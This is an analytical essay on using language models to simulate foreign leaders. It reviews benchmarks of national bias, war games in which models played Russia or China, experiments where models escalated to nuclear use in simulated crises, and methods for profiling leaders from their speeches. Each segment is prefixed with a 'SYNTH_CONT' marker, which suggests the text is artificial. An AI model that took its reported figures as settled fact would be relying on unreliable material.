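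Reputation may also explain why impersonations convince people so easily. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, a representative sample of 948 British citizens compared what guests on the BBC's *Question Time* had said with a model's imitation of the same guests, and the imitations scored higher for authenticity. Written text is tidier than live speech, which may account for some of the difference. But the result is also what one would expect if people judge authenticity against a speaker's public image, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on face validity.

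### Biases about countries and their leaders

A simulated leader may also inherit the model's assumptions about his country. The best-known test is the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI. They wrote 400 scenarios on topics like border disputes and alliances, and swapped different countries into them to make 66,473 questions. They then asked seven models what the country in each question should do.

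The models generally recommended less force and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and no model did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern held when the team kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. The models were also somewhat less likely to recommend cooperation to China and Russia, so they did not simply treat those countries as peaceful. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a version published in May, adds DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that was among the more escalatory.

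The models were giving advice, not predicting decisions, and one can advise a government against a war while expecting it to start one. The results therefore don't establish that a simulated Xi Jinping will be too restrained. The benchmark also has no correct answers, so it can show that a model treats countries differently but not which treatment is wrong.

Nuclear scenarios produced a different ranking. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on crises in which the deciding state was one of nine nuclear powers. These models have since been superseded, but are far more recent than those in the first benchmark. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine.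 France ranked close to Russia, so the ranking did not simply divide the West from its rivals.

Both rankings loosely fit what the countries are known for, since the United States and Britain have often intervened abroad and North Korea often makes nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues rightly caution that such differences may reflect real doctrine. The answers also varied between runs. When the team ran each crisis prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of them. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

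Early figures from this work should be read with caution. Before Donald Trump and Xi met in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. In the August paper, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and nearly all the nuclear choices were threats.

Researchers need a record of what countries did to judge whether a simulated difference between them is a caricature. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used UN Security Council voting records. Four fairly small or old models voted as each of the five permanent members on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. A simulated vote in favour counted as +1 if the country had voted against, and a simulated vote against counted as −1 if it had voted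 in favour. Errors involving an abstention counted as half a point in either direction. The simulated United States, Britain and France supported the drafts more than the real countries had.

Choi and colleagues also took resolutions that had passed, told the models they had been vetoed, and asked who had cast the veto. The models mostly named Russia. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member and is a sensible guess for anyone forced to pick one country. But a model that predicted a Russian veto on every draft resolution would simulate Russia poorly, since Russia votes for most resolutions.

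In one test of conflict forecasting, a language model in effect relied on places' reputation for worsening violence instead of judging each case. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B worked from memory alone on 210 cases from seven little-covered conflict zones, including Somalia, Myanmar and Yemen. It predicted escalation in every case, but escalation followed in only 53.

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) measured how favourably language models rate the leaders themselves. It asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of 197 states, adapted from opinion polls, and scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). In English, all eight rated democratic leaders higher on average than authoritarian ones. In Mandarin, the gap narrowed for six of the eight. DeepSeek V3's score for authoritarian leaders, for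 instance, rose from 0.02 in English to 0.15 in Mandarin, while its score for democratic leaders stayed at 0.20.

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, had four models rate six leaders. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi favourably, and its rating was higher in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. Its intermediate reasoning called the subject "highly sensitive" and included a decision not to comment on his domestic policies, so some of the favour probably came from deliberate restrictions rather than the training text.

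In a second experiment, the team told models how favourably to view a leader, then asked whether they agreed with false statements about him. Models told to view the leader more favourably agreed more readily with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears.

Neither audit tested whether a model's opinion of a leader changes the decisions it makes when playing him. It might not, since a good actor can play someone he dislikes. But because the language of the prompt can affect a model's answers, analysts can easily test a simulation by running it in more than one language. If a simulated Xi is conciliatory in Mandarin and belligerent in English, at least one version reflects the language of the prompt more than it reflects Xi.

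### Does richer material help?

Builders of leader simulations can reasonably reply that caricature may just result from prompts with too little detail. A prompt that says only "a hawkish president" leaves the model to fill in everything else from stereotype. On this view, a builder should supply speeches, past decisions and private relationships, and let the model reason at length before it chooses.

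The earlier tests partly support this view. Simulated finance chiefs became much less alike once the prompt included their past answers, but 500 answers per person helped digital twins little, probably because few of those answers were relevant to the new questions.

A detailed profile can also make caricature worse. A model given a long description of what is distinctive about someone may apply those traits even in the many cases where that person does what colleagues do. That would explain why profiles of judges' legal philosophy helped with dissents but hurt in other cases.

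Open-ended reasoning has a similarly mixed record. Simulated members of the European Parliament followed their personas more closely when the model wrote an answer before choosing an option. That should reduce flattening, but it could equally increase caricature, and the errors Cheng and Wang found were in open-ended answers. The model can also reason from the wrong material. In a small follow-up to the nuclear benchmark, a quarter of the answers given for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but an analyst would want to know whether China's leaders would keep that pledge in a losing war.

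The strongest test of the reply so far uses fictional characters. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 books, scripts and short stories part-way through and had models play the characters from that point. The personas were much more detailed than a typical prompt, covering traits, speech style, relationships, private knowledge, long-term motives and a memory of the plot. Half the stories were published in 2026, which reduces the risk that the models had seen them in training.

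Zhang and colleagues then examined 3,846 consequential choices by characters. For each one, they removed the personality from the prompt, kept the character's name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. Another model graded every action on a five-step scale: giving way, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing, and crossing a line with force, threats or deception.

The characters kept their personalities throughout, scoring between 87 and 96 out of 100 on average for knowledge, relationships and traits in interviews during the story. But the personality changed the strength of the action in fewer than one choice in five. In about three quarters of cases, the model without the personality already did something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model without the personality was usually more cautious, and in about one choice in six it held back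 where the character would have pressed on. Only seven of the 240 replayed stories ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill.

Five of the six models usually took extreme actions when the persona clearly called for them. The models strayed further from character in ordinary confrontations, where a determined person would keep pushing and a cautious one would wait. A character's interview score did not predict how much the persona affected its choices, so a simulated leader who answers every biographical question correctly may still act out of character.

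Fiction is an imperfect guide to politics because authors write confrontations for readers to enjoy, while real governments often wait. A model that tends to choose restraint may therefore match a real president's decisions more often than a fictional one's. A flattened simulation of Dravik could have a good record for the wrong reason and still miss the one threat he carries out.

Zhang and colleagues' method would be useful to analysts in any case. An analyst could run the same crisis twice, once with Dravik's full persona and once with an unnamed president who has the same information and options. If both recall the envoy and leave the strait open, the persona has affected only the wording, and the decision comes from the model rather than the persona.

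## War games in which a model played the adversary

In a war game, a simulated adversary has to respond to its opponents over several turns while specialists watch, which is close to how a government would use a leader simulation. The best-documented example is an Arctic crisis game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025, with ChatGPT playing Russia.

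### A simulated Russia in the Arctic

The human players were 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The game began with a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights, with an escort from Russia's Northern Fleet. The players had to work out whether the platform was a commercial venture or a military encroachment, and what to do about it. Each turn, they had 30 minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they failed, the alliance took no action that turn, though individual countries still could.

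ChatGPT received the same scenario and made one national decision per turn. Wolfe, whose report on the game came out in June 2026, calls the model "ChatGPT 4.0", which was already old by the time of the game. The institute's prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, such as the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the security services, with the largest weight for Putin's regime. The weights moved slightly during play. If NATO used force, for instance, the defence ministry gained 0.1. The prompt also included a penalty for escalation:

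penalty = (risk of NATO retaliation + risk of Chinese disapproval + risk of unrest at home) / 3

A gamemaster checked the model's decisions for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

The simulated Russia applied steady pressure without starting a fight. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began undersea operations that Russia could deny. In response, some officers wanted to keep pushing, while others feared that NATO would lose the argument in public.

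The officers and four Russia specialists who had not taken part (Glenn Corn, Mark Katz, Scott Cullinane and Eric Shiraev) assessed the model's play after the game. They found it coherent from turn to turn and recognised its mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations as Russian. Strategists call this grey-zone pressure, coercion that stays below the threshold of open conflict.

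Their main criticism was that the model was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never sent a personal message from one head of state to another, and never reacted out of proportion. One reviewer said Russia escalates as if playing a repeated game of chicken, which the model largely did not do. Its operations also ran too smoothly, with none of the bottlenecks, corruption and distorted reporting that hamper the real Russian state. Some participants felt the pressure rose step by step whatever NATO did.

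The escalation penalty probably explains much of what the reviewers liked and much of what they found missing. The designers rewarded the model for avoiding retaliation, so it stayed in the grey zone and took none of the risks that the specialists associate with Putin. Wolfe acknowledges that the penalty rewarded caution. That the reviewers recognised Russian behaviour is therefore partly evidence that the designers understood how Russia behaves.

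The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones. The second error is harder to judge, because a real government might well invent a legal basis for its actions. Wolfe lists the treaty citation among the model's inaccuracies, but also credits the model with forcing a useful debate by fabricating a legal framework. If a simulated Russia says something false, the players can't easily tell whether the model is imitating a Russian lie or making a mistake.

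The game is weaker evidence about simulating Putin than about simulating Russia. The prompt told the model to decide as "a coordinated apparatus" under Putin and his Security Council, but gave it no profile of how he makes decisions, how much risk he accepts or what provokes him. The model didn't behave recognisably like Putin, but that doesn't show that a model with a good profile would fail to imitate him.

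Wolfe recommends adding such a profile, with triggers such as a humiliation that makes Putin much more willing to take risks. This would probably make the simulated Russia more volatile, but whoever wrote the triggers would have decided when it became volatile. If the profile matched the reviewers' view of Putin, they would also find the next game more realistic, even if that view was wrong.

There was also no human red team for comparison, so nobody knows whether a retired diplomat playing Russia would have given the officers harder problems. The institute relied on the specialists to judge what was plausible, and Wolfe concedes that checking the accuracy of such behaviour is "inherently difficult". The institute also did not measure what the officers learned. Still, the game supports a modest version of the case for rehearsal, because a cheap, outdated model gave experienced officers specific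 problems that they disagreed about, and they had to defend their positions.

### Red Kraken

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise held eight months later, on 21 July 2026, about a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. Members of two House committees, on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, played the US government. An AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played China. Its builders had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

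Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, freight rail and the AI systems that schedule cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for three to five days. It then also targeted the software and contractors that connect ports, shippers and the military. In the third move, it attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the American side had left undefended and tried to corrupt the data behind its decisions.

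CSIS's account of the exercise doesn't establish its conclusion that a trained agent can be effective at "mimicking Beijing". The contest resembles a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields. A competent attacker of any nationality would put tokens where the defender has few. CSIS could have tested whether the Chinese material mattered by giving the same defences to an agent without it and comparing the two agents' targets.

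CSIS also notes that some of Red Kraken's moves resembled those of two real Chinese hacking groups, Volt Typhoon and Silk Typhoon. But both groups are well known, and the 150 operations in the training material very likely included theirs. A fairer test would have withheld the most recent operations and checked whether the agent could anticipate them. CSIS reports no such test, yet it recommends that Congress try out draft legislation against a capable agent of this kind. Members may well have learned something about how much military mobilisation depends on commercial software, which is a good reason to hold the exercise, but the exercise is not evidence about what Xi Jinping would order.

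### Do models play as people do?

Neither exercise put people and a model in the same role. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did, but the role was not an adversary's. Teams of national security experts and simulated teams separately played advisers to the American president, and China's behaviour was scripted. The study can therefore show whether a model plays like experienced people, but not whether it acts as China would.

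Reports of this study give different numbers of experts because it has two versions. The version Lamparth and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024 covered 107 experts in 21 teams and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later version covered 214 experts in 48 teams and added GPT-4o. The results below are from the later version.

In the game, a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. Each team first recommends rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team recommends what to do next. The two moves include 21 possible actions in total.

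| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive second move after a cautious first |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | n/a | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The middle column counts an action as a match if there was no statistically significant difference, which is a fairly generous definition. Even so, GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, matched the experts on the fewest actions. The percentages in the last column have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the experts were more likely than the models to stay cautious after starting that way.

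The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions made the models' choices more aggressive, so a setting unrelated to China or the president affected how close the game came to war.

In a further experiment, Lamparth and colleagues described the members of a simulated team as either all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths. The team's choices did not differ to a statistically significant degree in either move, for any of the three models. This seems to contradict the Snow Globe results, in which hawks went to war far more often than doves. Differences in design could explain it. In the Lamparth experiment, a single model wrote the lines of all six advisers and then chose from a fixed menu, and the president had given every team the same three priorities. The Snow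 Globe hawks had open-ended choices and explicit permission to start a war. The models Lamparth and colleagues tested are also old, and a current one might well make different choices for pacifists and sociopaths.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) tested six much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. It compared their choices with those of American students in four simulations: an Arctic dispute, a US–China–Taiwan crisis, tensions in the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one government or organisation. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second.

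These figures are less impressive than they look because each decision offered only three to six options. A player choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, even the best models may have done little better than chance.

Part of the fall may come from how the researchers ran the test. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices. Under the published prompt, a model gives its choices for both rounds in one reply, so the models apparently chose their second moves without knowing how the first had turned out. There is also no measure of how often two groups of students would have agreed, so it is hard to say how much agreement to expect.

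Agreement was highest for the wildfire, where most of the players wanted the same thing, and lowest for the Arctic. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and rarely reasoned like a government trying to weaken a rival. This fits what the specialists said about ChatGPT's Russia, but is much harder to reconcile with the best-known experiments on nuclear crises, in which models escalated readily.

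### Why simulated leaders escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. Both sides then chose privately and at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could depart from what they had announced.

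At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. In 76% of games, a side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the other's homeland with the largest weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), mentions only signalling, but Payne's paper gives 95% for tactical use as well.

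In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the gap is arithmetic. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained roughly 31 choices by the two sides together. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be

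1 − (1 − 0.02)³¹ ≈ 47%

That leaves about half of the 95% unexplained, and the rules of the game probably account for some of it. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. A side gained extra territory if it launched nuclear strikes on an opponent still using conventional weapons. Escalation also had drawbacks, including losses to a side's own forces and the risk that an accident would push its move further up the escalation ladder. But the models could see who had gained after every turn, and a player who learns from those results that escalation is rewarded is playing the game well.

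Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

The deadline games also show that past behaviour can mislead. Claude usually predicted its opponents' moves well in the games without deadlines. But in one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated much further than Claude had forecast, and won. A simulation based on how a leader behaves when he has time to wait could similarly misjudge what he will do when he is about to lose.

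League and Dawson found that the objective alone might account for a great deal. They built a game about a border dispute between two invented nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and ran three versions of it:

1. The players set their own aims. They avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations.
2. Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations.
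3. Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms. Nuclear use followed.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they say cannot settle the matter. Their players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either difference could explain why the first two versions stayed peaceful. Jensen and colleagues provide a little evidence about menus. When they reran some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all four subjects tested, including arms control, most of the models' alternatives were their usual answer with conditions added. Where the answer did change, it moved towards restraint or cooperation in eight cases and towards force in four. A menu may therefore make models somewhat more forceful, but this effect is small compared with the change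 in League and Dawson's third version.

Small changes to a model's settings or prompt can greatly affect how much it escalates. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, and all five models were prone to sudden escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment with Mistral 7B, the small model from the early Snow Globe tests, and scored every action by how escalatory it was. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average score by 48%. Asking each country to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%, while providing a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

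Elbaum and Panter offer these changes as easy ways to make AI advisers safer. The results are encouraging for that purpose, though they come from one weak model. They are less so for anyone who wants a realistic adversary. If a builder can halve a simulated president's aggression by changing one setting, she needs evidence from outside the game to know which setting resembles the real president.

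Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to the training data, while League and Dawson suspect the rules of the game. Both could be right, since the same model can play cautiously under one set of rules and recklessly under another. League and Dawson propose a sensible experiment that would hold the model and the scenario fixed and vary only the objective and the format of the moves. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs.

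### Invented countries and remembered history

Payne's two leaders strongly resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and anxious about looking weak after early setbacks abroad. Premier Beta rose from humble origins and is cunning, theatrical and hard to predict. Payne says the two states draw on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the Cuban missile crisis, but no model made concessions in any of the games.

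Each model played both leaders, and its style stayed much the same in both roles. Claude escalated in a controlled way, GPT-5.2 held back until a deadline approached, and Gemini was erratic. Payne uses this to argue that the Cold War background didn't determine the results. It is also a problem for simulating specific leaders, because the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the choice of leader. The personas did show up in the models' language. When playing Beta, for example, Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool". But Payne does not report how much a change of leader altered the same model's decisions, so the comparison between the effects of model and leader is rough.

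Games between invented states are useful for studying models because the designer controls every fact and a model can't remember what happened. But because the states are invented, the games can't test whether a model simulates a real leader. President Alpha has no character beyond the paragraph that describes him, and no real Alpha ever made a decision that researchers could compare with the model's. The outcome depends on the model, the persona text and the rules, so a game like this can show that GPT-5.2 becomes more aggressive as a deadline nears, but not that Putin does.

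Using real countries and leaders is the obvious remedy, but it brings back leakage, because a model may recite history. League and Dawson found this in their Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game, though they don't say how many games they played. They compare the result to earlier research in which language models did worse on familiar tasks when the rules changed, apparently because the models were reciting answers more than reasoning.

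An earlier project, *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023), simulated the world wars with language models acting as countries. When the researchers disguised the countries, the simulations departed from history. The United States was not neutral, the Ottoman Empire joined the wrong alliance, and countries signed non-intervention treaties that had never existed. When the researchers restored the real names and told the models to rely on their memories, the simulations tended to follow what actually happened. That instruction encouraged the models to recite history, so this result is less surprising than France's behaviour in the Napoleonic games.

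If a model playing Napoleon invades Russia in 1812, its decision matches the historical record perfectly, even if the game has removed every reason for the invasion. A model has no record of what a living leader will do next year, but it might repeat his most famous past decision whenever a new crisis looks similar. An analyst could apply the same rule, "he does what he did last time", without a simulation.

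League and Dawson suggest a way to detect when a model is repeating a leader's past decisions. Researchers would start with an accurate historical scenario and change it a little at a time until the model made a different choice from the historical one. For example, President Dravik once closed his strait for two days, so an analyst could replay that quarrel with steadily worse public finances. If the simulated Dravik closes the strait even when his government can't survive without the transit fees, the model is probably repeating the past. If he changes his mind at some point, the model is at least responding to the circumstances. But it may still have picked the wrong point, and the historical record can't be used to check, because the real Dravik never faced that choice.

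## What a leader's public record can and cannot reveal

Even a model that could play any persona faithfully, without exaggerating it or repeating history, would have only the material its builders could collect about President Dravik. For most foreign leaders, that material consists of their public statements and what other people have written about them. Political scientists were studying how much such material reveals long before chatbots existed, and their evidence suggests that it reveals a leader's general outlook fairly well and his next decision much less well.

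### Private information and reasons to mislead

The main theoretical reason for doubt comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, who asked why sensible governments ever fight. War is costly, so two governments in a dispute should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose they are dividing something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning everything, each can expect the following from a war:

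0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

Both would therefore do better with any division that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, both expect $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give them both that much.

Fearon argues that leaders can keep misjudging each other's strength and willingness to fight because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A leader knows more than outsiders do about the state of his army, his allies' promises and the losses he would accept. Sharing this information might prevent a needless war, but he can often get a better deal by seeming more willing to fight than he is. At other times he may hide his strength to protect a surprise attack, or his willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

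Fearon uses a simple model to explain why German leaders in 1914 would have learned little by asking Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. In the model, one state decides how much to take from a second state, which can first announce what it would fight to keep. If tough announcements made the first state take less, every government would make them, including those that would never fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement.

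The same logic limits any simulation built from speeches. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds that he is serious, after the speech = odds before × P(speech | serious) / P(speech | bluffing)

Dravik carries out one threat in ten, so the odds that he is serious are 1 to 9 before he speaks. If he gives the same furious speech whether or not he is serious, the probability stays at 10% after the speech. A model with access to all his speeches can't improve on that estimate by analyzing this one more closely. A costly action is more informative. If he calls up naval reserves in 80% of the cases where he is serious and 20% of those where he is bluffing, a call-up multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%.

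Fearon's result applies to statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, made by governments that act like one rational person. Real leaders sometimes reveal things by accident, and a president who promises war on television may lose support at home if he backs down. Public speech can therefore be informative, but officials who had other evidence seem to have relied on it less. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. Soviet actions affected the White House's assessment of Soviet resolve more than statements did, and private statements affected it more than public ones, which were noisier. This shows what persuaded American officials, who may have been wrong. But many persona prompts consist mainly of speeches, the kind of evidence that influenced those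 officials least.

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, extends Fearon's argument by claiming that if wars start because of what governments cannot learn about each other, explaining why one dispute led to war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Outsiders will therefore probably find it hardest to forecast the decisions about which a leader has most to hide. Gartzke's conclusion is too pessimistic as a general rule about leaders, since a decision to attend a summit, for example, may depend on nothing secret.

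### Decisions that no single person makes

Even complete knowledge of Dravik's mind would not always reveal what his country will do. In *Essence of Decision*, a 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison explained the same events using three different models:

1. **Rational actor.** The government behaves like one person who chooses the best means to an end.
2. **Organizational process.** Large organisations act according to their own routines, and leaders can only partly redirect them.
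3. **Governmental politics.** Officials with different interests and degrees of power bargain with each other, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

A leader simulation applies the first model to the leader instead of the government. That can fail even when the leader's intentions are clear. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Nikita Khrushchev's approval. A perfect simulation of Khrushchev might have correctly predicted that he would not order the attack, but an American president who relied on it would still have been surprised.

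Pozniak and Sania, drawing on Allison, point out that bureaucracies and domestic approval constrain diplomacy, so a single person with fixed aims does not determine the outcome. The problem is probably smaller in a dictatorship dominated by one man, though he also depends on what his subordinates report and how they carry out his orders. The designers of the Arctic war game tried to account for this by giving each Russian institution a numerical weight. But nobody outside Moscow knows the right weights, and they may change from one decision to the next.

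### How researchers infer beliefs from speech

Political psychologists who study leaders at a distance try only to infer how a leader sees politics in general. They assume that his words bear some relation to his thoughts, and his thoughts to his actions.

One of the main methods for analysing leaders from their public record began with Nathan Leites, who studied the Bolsheviks after the Second World War, when the US government wanted help understanding Soviet negotiators. Alexander George later reorganised Leites's complicated account into ten questions, and the answers make up a leader's "operational code". Five questions are about the political world, such as whether it is basically harmonious or full of conflict, and how much control a person has over events. The other five are about how to act in it, including how to handle risk and when to move.

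George's approach left a lot to the judgement of whoever answered the questions, so later researchers replaced much of that judgement with counting. Walker, Schafer and Young (1999), in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World*, set out the rules. A coder looks for verbs that describe one party doing something to another, notes whether the speaker's own side or someone else is acting, and puts each verb in one of six categories. These run from punishment (−3) to reward (+3). The best-known index ignores the size of these values and uses only their signs:

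index = share of cooperative statements − share of conflictual statements

It ranges from −1 to +1. Applied to what other parties do, it measures how friendly the speaker thinks the world is. Applied to what his own side does, it measures how cooperative his strategy is. The table codes an invented speech by Dravik:

| Statement | Who acts | Category | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Velland threatens our ports." | Other | Threaten | −2 |
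| "Its allies oppose our transit fees." | Other | Oppose | −1 |
| "They have frozen our money abroad." | Other | Punish | −3 |
| "Our southern neighbours support us." | Other | Support | +1 |
| "We have cut the fees for Velland's ships." | Self | Reward | +3 |
| "We ask Velland to come to talks." | Self | Appeal | +1 |
| "We promise merchant ships safe passage." | Self | Promise | +2 |
| "We will close the strait to foreign warships." | Self | Threaten | −2 |

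One of the four statements about others is cooperative and three are conflictual, so Dravik's view of the world scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. His own strategy scores 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. He presents himself as a reasonable man surrounded by enemies. The analyst cares about the threat to close the strait, but it counts no more than the invitation to talks, and the score is the same whether or not he means the threat.

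Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis uses speech to measure personality. Its seven traits include distrust of others, need for power, belief in one's ability to control events, and conceptual complexity, which is roughly how much nuance a person sees. Software measures complexity by comparing the number of words such as "possibility" and "trend" with the number of words such as "absolutely" and "certainly". Anyone who runs the same program on the same text gets the same score, which is an advantage over a chatbot, but the score may still be wrong about the leader.

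In *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, Dyson and Parent (2017) applied the operational code to more than a million words that Vladimir Putin spoke about foreign policy from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016. His view of the political world scored 0.48, the same as the average for 11 leaders of mainstream states, while five leaders of "rogue" states averaged 0.15. He was much more hostile when discussing terrorism. He also attributed more control over events to himself and Russia than either group of leaders did to themselves and their states.

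When Dyson and Parent divided Putin's speeches at the date of his intervention in Ukraine, they found that his hostility toward the United States, NATO and the European Union rose only afterwards. His average score on the three was 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. They take the timing as evidence that he is an opportunist and not a long-term strategist, but a strategist who wanted surprise would also have avoided sounding hostile in advance. They also cite Michael McFaul, an official in the Obama administration, who could not recall NATO expansion coming up in Barack Obama's meetings and calls with Russian leaders. This supports their view, though Putin had reasons to manage what he told an American president too. Either way, an analyst using the index would have had no warning that he was about to act.

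An average can also hide an important statement. In a 2007 speech in Munich, Putin attacked NATO's expansion at length, and a careful reader might have learned more from that one speech than from his average score over the decade. A language model could in principle identify such a speech, which is one advantage it has over methods that count verbs.

Walker and colleagues compared the operational codes, or political beliefs, of George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton with American conduct in Panama, Haiti, the Persian Gulf and Bosnia. The presidents' beliefs mattered more where the United States had a strong position and no vital interests at stake. Four conflicts are a very small sample, but if the pattern is general, a leader's beliefs have the least influence on the decisions that foreign governments most want to predict.

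### Public words and private recordings

All these methods depend on leaders meaning what they say in public. Researchers can rarely test this because few leaders record their private conversations, and they seldom get access to the recordings that do exist.

John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings. In 2009 the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared the operational codes in Kennedy's public and private statements and found them "remarkably similar". A 2000 study of the Cuban missile crisis found that Kennedy's code differed between his public and private statements and changed as the crisis went on, with signs of private belligerence at the start. Both findings can be correct, since a leader's public and private views can match over the course of a presidency but diverge during a two-week crisis.

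Kennedy also concealed how the crisis ended. He privately assured Khrushchev that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and his advisers kept this out of public accounts for years. A model trained only on what the public knew in 1963 would have learned that Kennedy won by standing firm.

Saddam Hussein is a harder test because he was a dictator with a reputation for deceit. From the early 1980s he had many of his meetings and telephone calls recorded, partly to keep track of what his ministers had promised, and American forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion. In 2014 two political scientists at the universities of Connecticut and California compared 58,000 words of his private conversation with 330,000 words of public speeches and interviews from 1977 to 2000.

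They measured how hostile he thought others were, how hostile his own approach was, how much control he believed he had, and how complex his thinking was. They scored each of these for his speech as a whole and separately for what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which made 16 comparisons between public and private. In 13 of them, the public and private scores were on the same side of the average for world leaders. In 13, the two scores were also within one standard deviation of each other, a measure of how much leaders typically differ.

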